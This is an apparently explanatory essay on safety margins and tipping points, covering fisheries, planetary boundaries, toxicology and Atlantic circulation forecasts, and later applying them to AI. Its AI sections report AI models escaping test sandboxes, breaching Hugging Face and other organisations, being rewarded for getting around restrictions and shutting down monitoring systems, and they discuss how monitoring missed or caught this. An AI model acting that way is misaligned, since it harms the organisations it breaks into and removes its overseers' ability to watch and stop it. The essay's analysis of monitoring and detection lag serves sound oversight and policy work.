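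Managers also need a rule for what to do once a stock enters the margin. For most stocks, when the estimate falls below a trigger, *B*<sub>pa</sub>, ICES advises reducing fishing pressure in proportion to the stock. If the trigger is 139,000 tonnes and the estimate is 120,000, the advised pressure is 86 per cent of normal. Because this reduction is gradual, a small error in the estimate causes only a small error in the advice. If the stock would not be above *B*<sub>lim</sub> by the end of the year even without fishing, ICES advises catching nothing.

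### What the fisheries formula leaves out

*σ* covers only the error in the estimate of the current stock, not the error in *B*<sub>lim</sub>. Mikael van Deurs and colleagues found considerable uncertainty when they tested the usual ways of estimating *B*<sub>lim</sub> on 51 stocks of small fish. In a contribution to a 2022 ICES review, van Deurs reports that the choice of method affected the result most and warns of "a hidden subjectivity". If the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, which can replace *σ*. With an error of 0.2 in the stock and 0.4 in *B*<sub>lim</sub>, the combined error is 0.45, and the limit rises from 1.4 to 2.1 times *B*<sub>lim</sub>.

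A larger margin doesn't help much if *B*<sub>lim</sub> is far too low. The same review compared 69 stocks and found that *B*<sub>lim</sub> ranged from 1.3 to 38 per cent of the estimated stock without fishing, with a median of 10 per cent. New Zealand considers closing a fishery at 10 per cent and requires a formal rebuilding plan at a threshold of 20 per cent or higher. Some fish also show an Allee effect, in which a small population grows more slowly per fish and may fail to recover even if fishing stops. Studies have found this effect in stocks below 15 to 25 per cent of their unfished size. The median *B*<sub>pa</sub> is 14 per cent, so a typical ICES stock could be above its limit and already in this range.

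The obvious remedy is to set *B*<sub>lim</sub> as a fixed share of the unfished stock, as other countries do. At a second workshop, some scientists objected that nobody knows the unfished size of a stock such as North Sea cod after such long, heavy fishing, and worried that scientists would be making decisions that belong to managers. *Workshop on ICES reference points* (Lordan, Orio and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 58 participants reached no consensus. A third group, Jacobsen, Aristegui-Ezquibela and colleagues, recommended in *Workshop on the calculation and evaluation of new reference points* that *B*<sub>lim</sub> should always be above the Allee threshold where scientists can estimate one. They also wanted calculations of safe fishing pressure to include the delay between advice and management.

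A calculated risk can be badly wrong if it leaves out practical details such as how fish stocks are assessed and quotas set each year. For five North Sea stocks, scientists compared ICES's standard software with fuller simulations that included these steps. The results conflicted for every stock except haddock. For whiting, the standard software gave 0.172 as the best fishing rate, while the simulations put the highest rate that met the 5 per cent criterion at 0.10 to 0.11.

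The formula also cannot account for changes in the sea. ICES considers its related targets for long-term yield valid for only about five to ten years, because prey, predators and the climate all change.

Finally, the 5 per cent risk level is a choice, and it suits reversible harm. Most fish stocks, for example, can recover from a bad year. But an independent 5 per cent risk every year gives a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure in twenty years. For permanent harm, people might therefore want a risk of one in a thousand, which replaces 1.645 with 3.09. With a *σ* of 0.4, this raises the margin factor from 1.9 to 3.4. The larger margin also depends more heavily on the bell curve being accurate far from its centre, where there is little data to check it.

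### Planetary boundaries

Where nobody can estimate a *σ*, scientists may still agree on a range for the critical level. In *A safe operating space for humanity* (2009), Johan Rockström and colleagues proposed limits, which they call boundaries, for nine global processes, including climate change, biodiversity loss and freshwater use. For each process they could quantify, they estimated a zone of uncertainty in which the critical level might lie and set the boundary at the cautious end.

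The zone for carbon dioxide was based on ancient climates. The planet was largely free of ice until the concentration fell to about 450 ppm, plus or minus 100, so the zone ran from 350 to 550 ppm. Rockström and colleagues set the limit at 350. If doubling carbon dioxide causes 3 °C of warming, 350 ppm eventually leads to about 1 °C. The concentration passed 350 ppm in the late 1980s and is now above 420.

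In 2015, Will Steffen and colleagues lowered the top of the zone of uncertainty for atmospheric carbon dioxide from 550 to 450 ppm but kept the boundary at 350 ppm. Lowering the top to 400 ppm would not have changed the boundary either, because it is set at the cautious end of the zone, where the evidence is usually weakest. No probability is attached to the boundary, so nobody can say whether staying at 350 ppm leaves a 5 per cent risk or a 0.5 per cent risk.

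The main criticism is that many of the nine processes may have no global critical level. Linus Blomqvist, Ted Nordhaus and Michael Shellenberger argued in 2012 that this was true of six of them. Draining a river harms the people and wildlife that depend on it, but there may be no worldwide total of water use at which the planet changes state. Evidence from ecosystems gives this criticism some support. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) cites an extensive analysis of field data that rarely detected thresholds, but it also notes that records long and good enough to detect them are scarce.

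Steffen and colleagues replied that a boundary is not meant to be a critical level. Where no global threshold is known, it marks a rising risk that the Earth will become less able to absorb shocks. They also wanted the boundary to give people time to react to early warnings. This is a reasonable defence of having a limit, but the exact number remains a matter of judgement, much like the choice of 2 °C.

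### Uncertainty factors in toxicology

Toxicologists set limits for thousands of chemicals, most of which nobody can test on people at harmful doses. They usually start with the highest dose that caused no observed harm in animals and divide it by 100. Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed this factor in 1954. Regulators now usually explain it as a factor of 10 because people may be more sensitive than the animals, times another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If the highest dose that causes no observed harm in rats is 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 mg per kilogram a day. Regulators may add further factors of up to 10, for example if the study was short or if even the lowest dose tested did harm.

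This hundredfold margin is much larger than those used in fisheries. If *B*<sub>pa</sub> were 100 times *B*<sub>lim</sub>, the formula would imply a *σ* of 2.8 instead of 0.2. But toxicologists did not derive the factor from a target probability, and critics object that its level of protection is unknown. Multiplying several cautious factors may produce a limit far stricter than anyone intended, while a factor of 100 may be too small to protect an unusually sensitive group.

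The starting dose may be set too high because small experiments can miss harm. Suppose a dose injures 10 per cent of animals. In a test on ten animals, there is a 35 per cent chance that none is injured and the dose looks harmless. With fifty animals, the chance is 0.5 per cent. A company that runs a smaller study may therefore get a more lenient limit.

Toxicologists have answered this second criticism fairly well. They increasingly fit a curve to the results and estimate the dose that would cause a small, fixed amount of harm, such as an effect in an extra 10 per cent of animals. They then start from the lower end of the uncertainty range for that dose, so a small study, which gives a wider range, leads to a stricter limit. The main defence of the factors themselves is that they are simple, consistent and supported by experience. Comparisons across many substances suggest that a factor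 of 10 covers most of the differences between species and between people. That defence depends on having many earlier cases to compare, which don't exist for the first activity of its kind.

### Critical slowing down

Better measurement allows a smaller safety margin. In principle, it could replace the margin altogether if there were a reliable sign that a system was near its critical level. The most studied sign is critical slowing down, in which a system near a tipping point takes longer to recover from small disturbances.

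*Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* describes how a shallow lake can be either clear and full of plants or cloudy with algae under the same conditions. In the clear state, plants hold down the mud and compete with algae, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. If a storm stirs up mud, the plants help the water clear again. But fertiliser running off farmland feeds the algae, which shade the plants and weaken this recovery. At the tipping point, the processes that clear the water no longer outweigh those that cloud it, and the lake stops returning to its clear state.

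Suppose that a share *a* of any disturbance remains after a year, and that a new random disturbance arrives each year:

deviation next year = *a* × deviation this year + new disturbance

If the new disturbances have variance *s*², the variance *V* of the lake's state must satisfy *V* = *a*²*V* + *s*², which gives

*V* = *s*² / (1 − *a*²)

As *a* approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the swings grow very large. The correlation between one year and the next, called the autocorrelation, equals *a*. Scientists can therefore look for rising variance and autocorrelation without knowing exactly how the lake works. *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010) describes methods that track such an indicator, which should reach 1 at the tipping point.

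Most forecasts assume a standard type of tipping point called a saddle-node bifurcation, in which the stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. Near the tipping point, the speed of recovery falls with the square root of the remaining distance to it. The table shows a system that initially takes a year to recover halfway from any disturbance.

| Distance left to the tipping point | Time to recover halfway | Autocorrelation (*a*) | Variance compared with the start |
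|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 year | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 2 years | 0.71 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 5 years | 0.87 | 3.1 |
| 1% | 10 years | 0.93 | 5.8 |

When the system has covered three quarters of the distance to the threshold, the variance is only 50% higher than at the start. The signals are strongest when the system has almost reached the threshold.

Early warning signals are also hard to measure. With twenty yearly readings, the typical error in an estimated autocorrelation of 0.71 is about 0.16, which is too large to distinguish it reliably from 0.50. Even comparing two periods of 100 years each would give only a borderline result. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) shows that the method can work in a complex climate model. Signals appeared up to 250 years before the circulation collapsed, but only after about 550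 years of monitoring. Direct measurements across the Atlantic at 26° N began only in 2004.

Some systems collapse without slowing down first. A large shock can push a healthy system into another state, and so can a rapid change in conditions if the system can't adjust quickly enough. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) counts both as tipping, although neither requires the system to reach the kind of critical level that the warning signals detect. False alarms are possible too, because variance also rises when the weather becomes more variable or the instruments get worse.

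The evidence from real systems is mixed. *Resilience and Resource Management* cites two real-world examples. In the first, Stephen Carpenter and colleagues deliberately changed the food web of a whole lake by adding predatory fish, and frequent measurements showed warning signals more than a year before the change was complete. The second, a study of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, also found slowing beforehand, but researchers chose those eight records because a change had occurred. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings pointed out in 2012 that such a selection can make a weak signal look reliable, because it leaves out systems that drifted in the same way by chance and never tipped. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found that the signals are of limited use in ordinary monitoring records.

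### Whether a warning leaves time to act

Even a correct warning is useful only if people can still prevent the collapse. Reinette Biggs, Stephen Carpenter and William Brock tested this in *Turning back from the brink* (2009), using a simulated lake fishery. Large predatory fish eat smaller fish, which eat the predators' young. When adult predators are plentiful, they protect their young by limiting the number of smaller fish. If the adults become too scarce, few of their young survive, and small fish come to dominate the lake.

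Biggs and her colleagues pushed the lake towards this shift through more angling, which managers can stop quickly, and through building houses along the shore, which removes trees that would otherwise fall into the water and give young fish somewhere to hide. Managers can stop the building and replant, but new trees take decades to grow and fall.

Managers could still reverse the shift after it had begun by sharply reducing the angling catch, but if shoreline development was the cause, they had to start restoring the habitat well before the shift. The warning signal was genuine but often came too late, because variance and the other indicators rose strongly only once the shift was under way. Waiting for a warning therefore worked only for an activity that managers could cut quickly.

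The study simulated one type of lake, so managers of other systems can't use it to estimate how many years they have. Biggs and her colleagues also made a practical suggestion that applies more widely. They thought researchers should look for a specific indicator value at which managers should act, because managers who see only that an indicator is rising don't know when to respond. That value would itself be a limit with a safety margin.

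*Living dangerously on borrowed time during slow, unrecognized regime shifts* (Hughes et al., 2013) gives a more hopeful reason why acting after an overshoot can still work. Many large systems change slowly after passing a tipping point, so people may have years or decades to bring conditions back to a safer level before the new state becomes permanent. A forest that can no longer replace its old trees, for example, may stand for a century. But a slow decline is easy to miss or deny, and each generation may take the state it grew up with as normal. Hughes and colleagues regard persuading people to act during this period as the main problem.

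### Forecasts of an Atlantic collapse

The most prominent attempt to predict the date of a collapse from early warning signals concerns the Atlantic overturning circulation. Warm surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth, and the heat it carries keeps north-western Europe mild. Melting ice and heavier rain add fresh water, which makes the surface water lighter and less likely to sink.

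Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, forecast that the circulation will collapse if emissions continue on their current path, with a central estimate of 2057 and a 95 per cent range of 2025 to 2095. Because direct measurements are so recent, they used sea surface temperatures south of Greenland from 1870 to 2020 as a proxy for its strength. They found rising variance and autocorrelation, fitted a saddle-node model that moves steadily towards its tipping point, and calculated when it would reach that point.

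In *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data* (2024), Maya Ben-Yami and colleagues objected to the forecast of when the Atlantic circulation will tip. The forecast assumes that the circulation has a particular kind of tipping point and will keep moving towards it at a constant rate. It also uses one patch of ocean to represent a current that spans the Atlantic. Ships took few temperature measurements in the 19th century, and researchers have filled the gaps statistically, which can change the record's variance and autocorrelation even if nothing changed in the ocean. When Ben-Yami and colleagues repeated the calculation with other datasets and proxies, the predicted dates ranged from 2050 to 8065.

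The 95 per cent range in the original forecast therefore covers only the uncertainty within one model and one choice of data, as *σ* does in the fisheries formula. The objection removes the reason to prefer 2057 to a much later date for the circulation's collapse, but it also removes any assurance that the collapse is far off.

Van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) looked for a warning signal in the physics of the Atlantic overturning circulation (AMOC). In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, they slowly added fresh water to a detailed climate model until the circulation collapsed. The amount of fresh water it carried across the southern edge of the Atlantic reached a minimum before the collapse, and reconstructions of the real ocean suggest that this amount is moving toward such a minimum. The usual statistical signals depended on which stretch of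 the simulation was analysed.

Baker, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, exposed 34 climate models to extreme greenhouse gas levels and large amounts of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water to the surface. The same year, Sybren Drijfhout and colleagues examined simulations that continue beyond 2100. The circulation eventually became extremely weak in every model with high emissions and in some with lower emissions. Both findings can be true, because the circulation can become extremely weak without stopping. Even then, Europe could lose most of the heat that the circulation now brings it.

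van Westen and Dijkstra (2026) added another possible warning in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse*. In their ocean simulation, the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years, a few decades before the circulation collapsed. Satellites show a slower northward movement since 1993, which they treat as indirect evidence that the circulation is already weakening. If the jump is a real precursor, it might leave about as much time as it takes to phase out emissions, but the result comes from a single simulation without an interacting atmosphere.

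The dispute remains open in late 2026. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility*, published in June, notes that warning indicators suggest the circulation is losing stability, while recent work has found mechanisms that should stabilise it. None of the models in the last IPCC assessment showed an abrupt collapse this century, but the IPCC had less confidence in that finding than before. In September, *Predicting tipping points* questioned whether the collapses in simulations are shifts between two stable states or only temporary responses. If they are temporary, a saddle-node model would be the wrong basis for a forecast.

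Without a usable date, people who want to protect the circulation need a safety margin again. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put the critical level of warming for the circulation between 1.4 and 8.0 °C, with a best estimate of 4.0 °C. The planetary boundaries method would set the limit at the bottom of that range, 1.4 °C, which is about the present level. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the critical level is below 1.4 °C, and that the uncertainty follows the same kind of curve as in the fisheries formula, centred on 4.0 °C. Someone who accepted a one-in-five risk of exceeding the critical level could then set the limit at about 2.3 °C.

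## How far AI development has steep and late-appearing harms

Scientists developed margins, warning signals and rules for handling delay for fisheries, lakes, chemicals and the climate. These methods suit AI development only if its harms also rise steeply and appear late, and the evidence for that is mixed. Some dangerous abilities go from rare to routine after a small improvement in the system. The delays range from minutes, for a model that escapes from a test, to years, for harm spread thinly over millions of users.

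### Small gains in reliability, large gains in success

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, works through a long task by itself. If a task has 32 steps, the agent succeeds at each with probability *p*, and a single failure ends the attempt, then the chance of finishing is *p*<sup>32</sup>.

| Reliability per step | Average number of steps completed | Chance of finishing all 32 |
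|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% |
| 99.9% | 31.5 | 97% |

On a task with many steps, raising an agent's success rate per step from 80 to 90 per cent makes little visible difference, because the agent still nearly always fails the task, but raising it from 90 to 99 per cent turns a rare success into the normal result. If harm occurs only when an agent finishes such a task, the damage function closely resembles a step function. But the average number of steps completed rises more evenly, so people who track it can see the change coming.

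The rise also begins earlier when an agent can easily try again. An agent with about a 3 per cent chance of finishing on each attempt has an even chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts, and a 97 per cent chance in a hundred. Defenders can delay the rise if they notice the failed attempts and prevent further ones.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Its researchers reported in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) that, on a fixed computing budget, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for a model from August 2024 to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. No model completed the whole attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had done so in 3 of 10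 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, which still never finished.

The formula fits these results only roughly. An average of 22 steps implies a reliability of about 97.6 per cent per step, and therefore success in 46 per cent of attempts, while an average of 16 implies success in 21 per cent. The actual success rates were 30 per cent and zero. Ten attempts are too few to prove much, but a shortfall is plausible because the formula assumes that all steps are equally hard, and a few difficult ones can stop most attempts. The formula shows why success can come suddenly after a long period of partial progress, but it does not predict when. The simulated network also had no active defenders, so the results provide little evidence about attacks on a well-protected company.

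### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have worried about possible sudden gains in AI abilities since at least 2022, when Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. In arithmetic, for example, models scored close to zero up to a certain size and then improved sharply.

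Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that such jumps were mostly an artefact of scoring. If a model gets each digit of a sum right with probability *p*, it gets a four-digit answer entirely right with probability *p*<sup>4</sup>. Steady improvement on individual digits therefore looks like a sharp rise when only perfect answers count. In one large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two harsh scoring rules. Schaeffer and his colleagues also made ordinary image-recognition models appear to gain abilities suddenly by scoring them harshly.

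This was a strong objection to the claim that something abrupt happens inside the models. It offers less reassurance about harm, because many harms are also all-or-nothing. A thief who knows three of the four digits of a code still can't open the safe at the first attempt. The objection is more useful for showing that a smoother measure may underlie a sudden success and give some warning of it.

Later work supports parts of both positions. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found in 2024 that, even when scoring gave partial credit, performance on some tests stayed at chance until a model's pretraining loss (its average error in predicting text) fell below a certain value. Charlie Snell and colleagues showed the same year that giving smaller models extra training on a task makes the ability appear earlier. They used this effect to predict, in some cases, when the ability would appear in models trained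 with up to four times as much computation.

In 2025, Rosie Zhao and colleagues reported training many small models that differed only in their random starting values. Near the point where an ability appeared, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task and one that had not. Scale changed the odds that a model learned the task. Developers who test one model near such a point may therefore learn little about the next one, even if they build both the same way.

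None of these studies measured harm, and most used models far weaker than those of 2026. Their results make abrupt gains on particular tasks plausible and sometimes predictable, but they don't identify a critical level for AI development as a whole.

### How long the incidents of 2026 went unnoticed

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models for hacking ability when they left their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) regards the breach as evidence that abilities measured in simulations such as AISI's also apply to real systems. The breach is also the best-documented case of a delay between a harm beginning and becoming apparent.

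Warning signs appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Metz and Stone report in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that by 26 May, models under test had reached the open internet and an internal team had noticed. On 27 June a security tool flagged suspicious activity by the agents, but the staff on call decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* cites a Reuters timeline that dates the first attempts to escape the test environment to 9 July and the breach to 11 to 13 July.

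Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the attack first but could not identify the model behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of publication without realising that its own models were responsible. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered an intrusion in its own systems on 19 July. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that they had already been cancelled, and understood that the two incidents were one.

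The table shows this and other incidents, with a dash where the reports cited here give no date.

| Incident | Happened | Discovered | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models reach the internet during tests | By 26 May | About 26 May | August |
| OpenAI models breach Hugging Face | 11–13 July | By 16 July by Hugging Face; 20 July by OpenAI as its own models' doing | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
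| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | – | 30 July |
| Meta models hack real systems during tests | – | – | By 26 August |
| AI hack of an Australian government website | – | – | After the Hugging Face breach |
| OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | 20 September | Within 15 minutes | By 25 September |

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) gives the dates for Anthropic. The first of these breaches may have happened more than three months before the announcement, but Anthropic may have known about it for some of that time, so the gap does not show how long detection took. Axios mentions the Meta incidents, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the Australian one. The Press Trust of India dates the last incident to 20 September.

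The detection lag for the Hugging Face breach was therefore at most five days for the victim and nine for the company responsible. The 46 days between 26 May and the start of the breach were mostly a response lag, because staff had already seen models escape. The escapes were a milder harm of the same kind, but the staff who saw them did not treat them as a reason to stop.

There may also have been a physical lag, with the cause in place before any outsider suffered harm. Axios reports that OpenAI found cases in which training had rewarded models for getting around their restrictions, which can reinforce such behaviour. Nobody has shown how much those rewards contributed.

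Safeguards also slowed part of the response. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Its staff switched to a model they could run themselves and finished the analysis in hours, when it would normally take days.

These delays are short compared with those for ozone or the climate, but AI abilities also change quickly. If the relevant level of activity doubled every four months, it would grow by about 30 per cent in 46 days. People would therefore have to begin stopping at 77 per cent of the critical level to avoid passing it, which is manageable if that level is known.

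The table can't show how long detection usually takes, because it leaves out undiscovered incidents, which have the longest lags. California's attorney general alleges in a lawsuit, reported by ITPro, that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a loss of control. No court has tested that claim yet, but it suggests that the published cases may be a small and unrepresentative selection.

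### A replay with better monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its new monitoring system switched on. The system would have alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI believes the alert would have given its staff time to intervene.

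OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI's *OpenAI* notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI also expanded the system after the incident, so the replay tested it on behaviour its engineers already knew about. A harder test would use incidents they had never seen and also count false alarms. OpenAI's monitors for this kind of misbehaviour were not running during the original evaluation, so part of the improvement comes from switching them on.

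The September incident is better evidence because it was real. A model in training reached the internet, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. Business Today adds that the team could investigate while the training run was still under way. One success can't show how many escapes the system misses, but it suggests that better monitoring can cut the detection lag for this kind of incident from days to minutes.

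A faster alarm does not by itself shorten the response lag. On 27 June an alarm went off, people looked into it and the evaluation continued. To benefit from the 30 hours, staff would need to know in advance which alerts require them to stop a run.

### Harms that build up slowly

This kind of monitoring is meant to detect events, such as an escape or a break-in, but other harms have no clear beginning. Suppose that long conversations with a chatbot raise by 5 per cent the risk of a mental disorder that affects 1,000 people per million each year. A million users would then have about 1,050 cases a year instead of 1,000. Chance alone makes such a count vary by about 32 in either direction, so the extra 50 cases would be hard to distinguish from random variation.

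With 100 million users, there would be 5,000 extra cases and a chance variation of only about 316. Researchers could easily see the increase if they knew the normal rate to well within 5 per cent. They would usually estimate that rate from people who don't use chatbots, but those people become fewer and less typical as use spreads. Researchers also couldn't prove the cause from any single case, because 20 of every 21 would have happened anyway.

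Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, examined whether rules for reporting AI incidents would catch steep, late-appearing harms. They wrote eight criteria, based on existing AI law and on practice in finance, public health and other fields, and applied them to ten incidents. Five incidents qualified for escalation, meaning an international response, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither. The method worked well for sudden, severe events with an identifiable cause, such as a state-sponsored cyberattack.

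In two of the five cases, the harm built up over many incidents. In one, the chatbot Grok generated sexual or intimate images of people who had not consented, at a peak rate of around 6,700 an hour. In the other, many users suffered psychological harm from talking to chatbots. Both cases qualified only because one criterion lets assessors group incidents with a common cause; no single image or conversation would have been enough. The usual question of whether the harm would have happened without the AI could not be answered for an individual conversation.

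Current laws mostly lack such a rule. California's SB 53, which covers developers of the most advanced models, sets its thresholds for a single incident, which must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage to property. Incidents that each stay below these thresholds need not trigger a report, however often they happen. Most of the reporting duties in SB 53 and the EU's AI Act also begin only after harm is confirmed, so they can't shorten a physical lag.

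The scale of the possible harm is large but uncertain. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many people show such signs without using a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't mean that ChatGPT harmed them. They also cite an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations, which found a severe potential to disempower the user in fewer than one in a thousand, though that share increased between late 2024 and late 2025.

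For continuous harms like these, Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and react when losses exceed a set tolerance. A regulator would look for an unusual change in the rate or severity of harm instead of waiting for a single event. Companies would first have to agree on common definitions, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures measure different things and cannot be added together. A tolerance based on recent experience could also miss harm, because the baseline already includes any harm that began before measurement did, and a slow enough increase may never look unusual.

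### When waiting prevents the evidence from appearing

The companies that might cause slow harms hold most of the information needed to detect them. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that this makes it a mistake to demand strong evidence before passing any rules. Companies have little reason to publish records that could damage them. If they have no duty to publish, lawmakers see few documented harms and may then decide there is too little evidence to impose one.

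Their main example is Bing Chat, which Microsoft released in February 2023. The chatbot sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on how it had arisen. Outside researchers therefore learned little from the failure, even though it is better to learn from one that did hardly any damage than from a more harmful one.

Casper and colleagues also argue that the available evidence is skewed towards harms that are easy to measure or have happened before. Researchers can easily count openly abusive statements about a group, but subtler bias often remains after developers train a model to avoid such statements. A review of safety tests found that many mostly reflected a model's general ability. A good record may also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before breaking apart on its tenth, and those successes made it easier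 for engineers to neglect warnings.

Casper and his co-authors distinguish rules on what developers may do from rules on how they do it, such as a duty to document tests or report incidents. A lack of evidence is a good reason to adopt the second kind of rules because they would produce the missing evidence. It is a much weaker reason for a numerical limit, which restricts the activity itself.

Many of their opponents would accept part of this. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, whom Casper and colleagues criticise, asked in 2024 for strong evidence before "highly committal policy", but they also called for incident reporting and monitoring. On collecting evidence, the two sides disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to provide it. Casper and colleagues compare the calls for more evidence to those the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used to delay regulation. The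 comparison is a reason to check who benefits from waiting, but it doesn't show that the risks of AI are as real as those of smoking.

The events of 2026 only partly fit the argument. Hugging Face and OpenAI both published detailed accounts that they, not a regulator, had written. But OpenAI published its account after another company had reported the breach, and the public learned about the late-May escapes only in August. If regulators or other companies had known in June, they might have looked for the same behaviour before July.

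### Where the comparison with climate change fails

Climate scientists have an agreed way to estimate warming from emissions. They dispute the exact value, but the range is narrow enough to plan with. There is no comparable way to predict the harm an AI model will do from the computation used to train it. Even the chance that an agent will finish a 32-step task doesn't give the chance of harm, because harm also depends on who uses the agent, for what purpose and against what defences.

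In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that estimating the probability of a disaster from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) is meaningless, because no past data exist for checking predictions. That is too strong if it rules out all rough estimates, which people sometimes have to act on. But nobody can supply a well-founded *σ* for AI, so the fisheries formula can't produce a trustworthy margin.

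AI also has no single stock that builds up, as CO₂ does, so there can be no equivalent of the carbon budget. If two companies train equally capable models, the worst that any one model can do stays about the same, although more people may have access to such a model. Stopping half the companies would therefore do little to reduce that worst case if the most advanced ones carried on.

This difference helps, because a developer that still controls a model can switch it off. But once a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, have been published or stolen, anyone with a copy can keep using it, and nobody can recall all the copies. Later misuse of these models is the closest equivalent in AI to committed harm.

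Some AI harms depend on people's intentions, which the physics of warming does not. A criminal or a hostile government can look for the least protected target and the model with the weakest safeguards, so the industry's average level of safety is a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse. AI systems, unlike the climate, can also interfere with the instruments used to monitor them. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's models shut down monitoring systems during earlier tests. The usual early warning methods assume that such interference doesn't happen.

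Finally, scientists needed decades to refine the case for 1.5 °C, and the climate changed slowly enough for their earlier work to remain useful. AI evaluations become outdated much faster. In AISI's tests, no model had finished the 32-step attack by the end of February 2026, and one had done so by April. Anyone who set a limit in March assuming that no model could finish such an attack would have had to revise it within weeks.

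## Which quantity to limit in AI: training compute, pretraining loss or capability

A limit on AI development has to apply to a proxy for harm, and there are three main candidates. Lawmakers have mostly chosen training compute, the amount of computation used to make a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed pretraining loss, a model's average error in predicting text. AI companies' own safety frameworks rely on capability, meaning what a model can do in tests. A developer knows the compute before training starts and the loss during training. Capability is much more closely related to the harm, but a developer can measure it properly only towards the end of training.

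### Training compute

People count compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. For a language model, a common estimate is

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and the tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. For every token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and another four to work out how to improve it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 1.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer chooses the number of parameters and tokens in advance. A very large run is also hard to hide, because reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in 100 days takes about 29,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if they run at 40 per cent of their top speed.

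Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks found, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. In California, developers must publish a safety report with each new model above that threshold, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. These laws use compute to decide which developers have duties, but they don't forbid anyone to train a larger model. A limit would need a further rule about when to stop.

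Neither the American nor the EU threshold came from an estimate of harm. The American one goes back to an executive order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and his successor revoked. It required reports on models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which was more than any known model had used. Two months later, EU negotiators settled on 10<sup>25</sup>, low enough to include GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10<sup>25</sup>. The tenfold difference mostly reflects whether policymakers wanted to cover the leading models of 2023 or only the generation after them.

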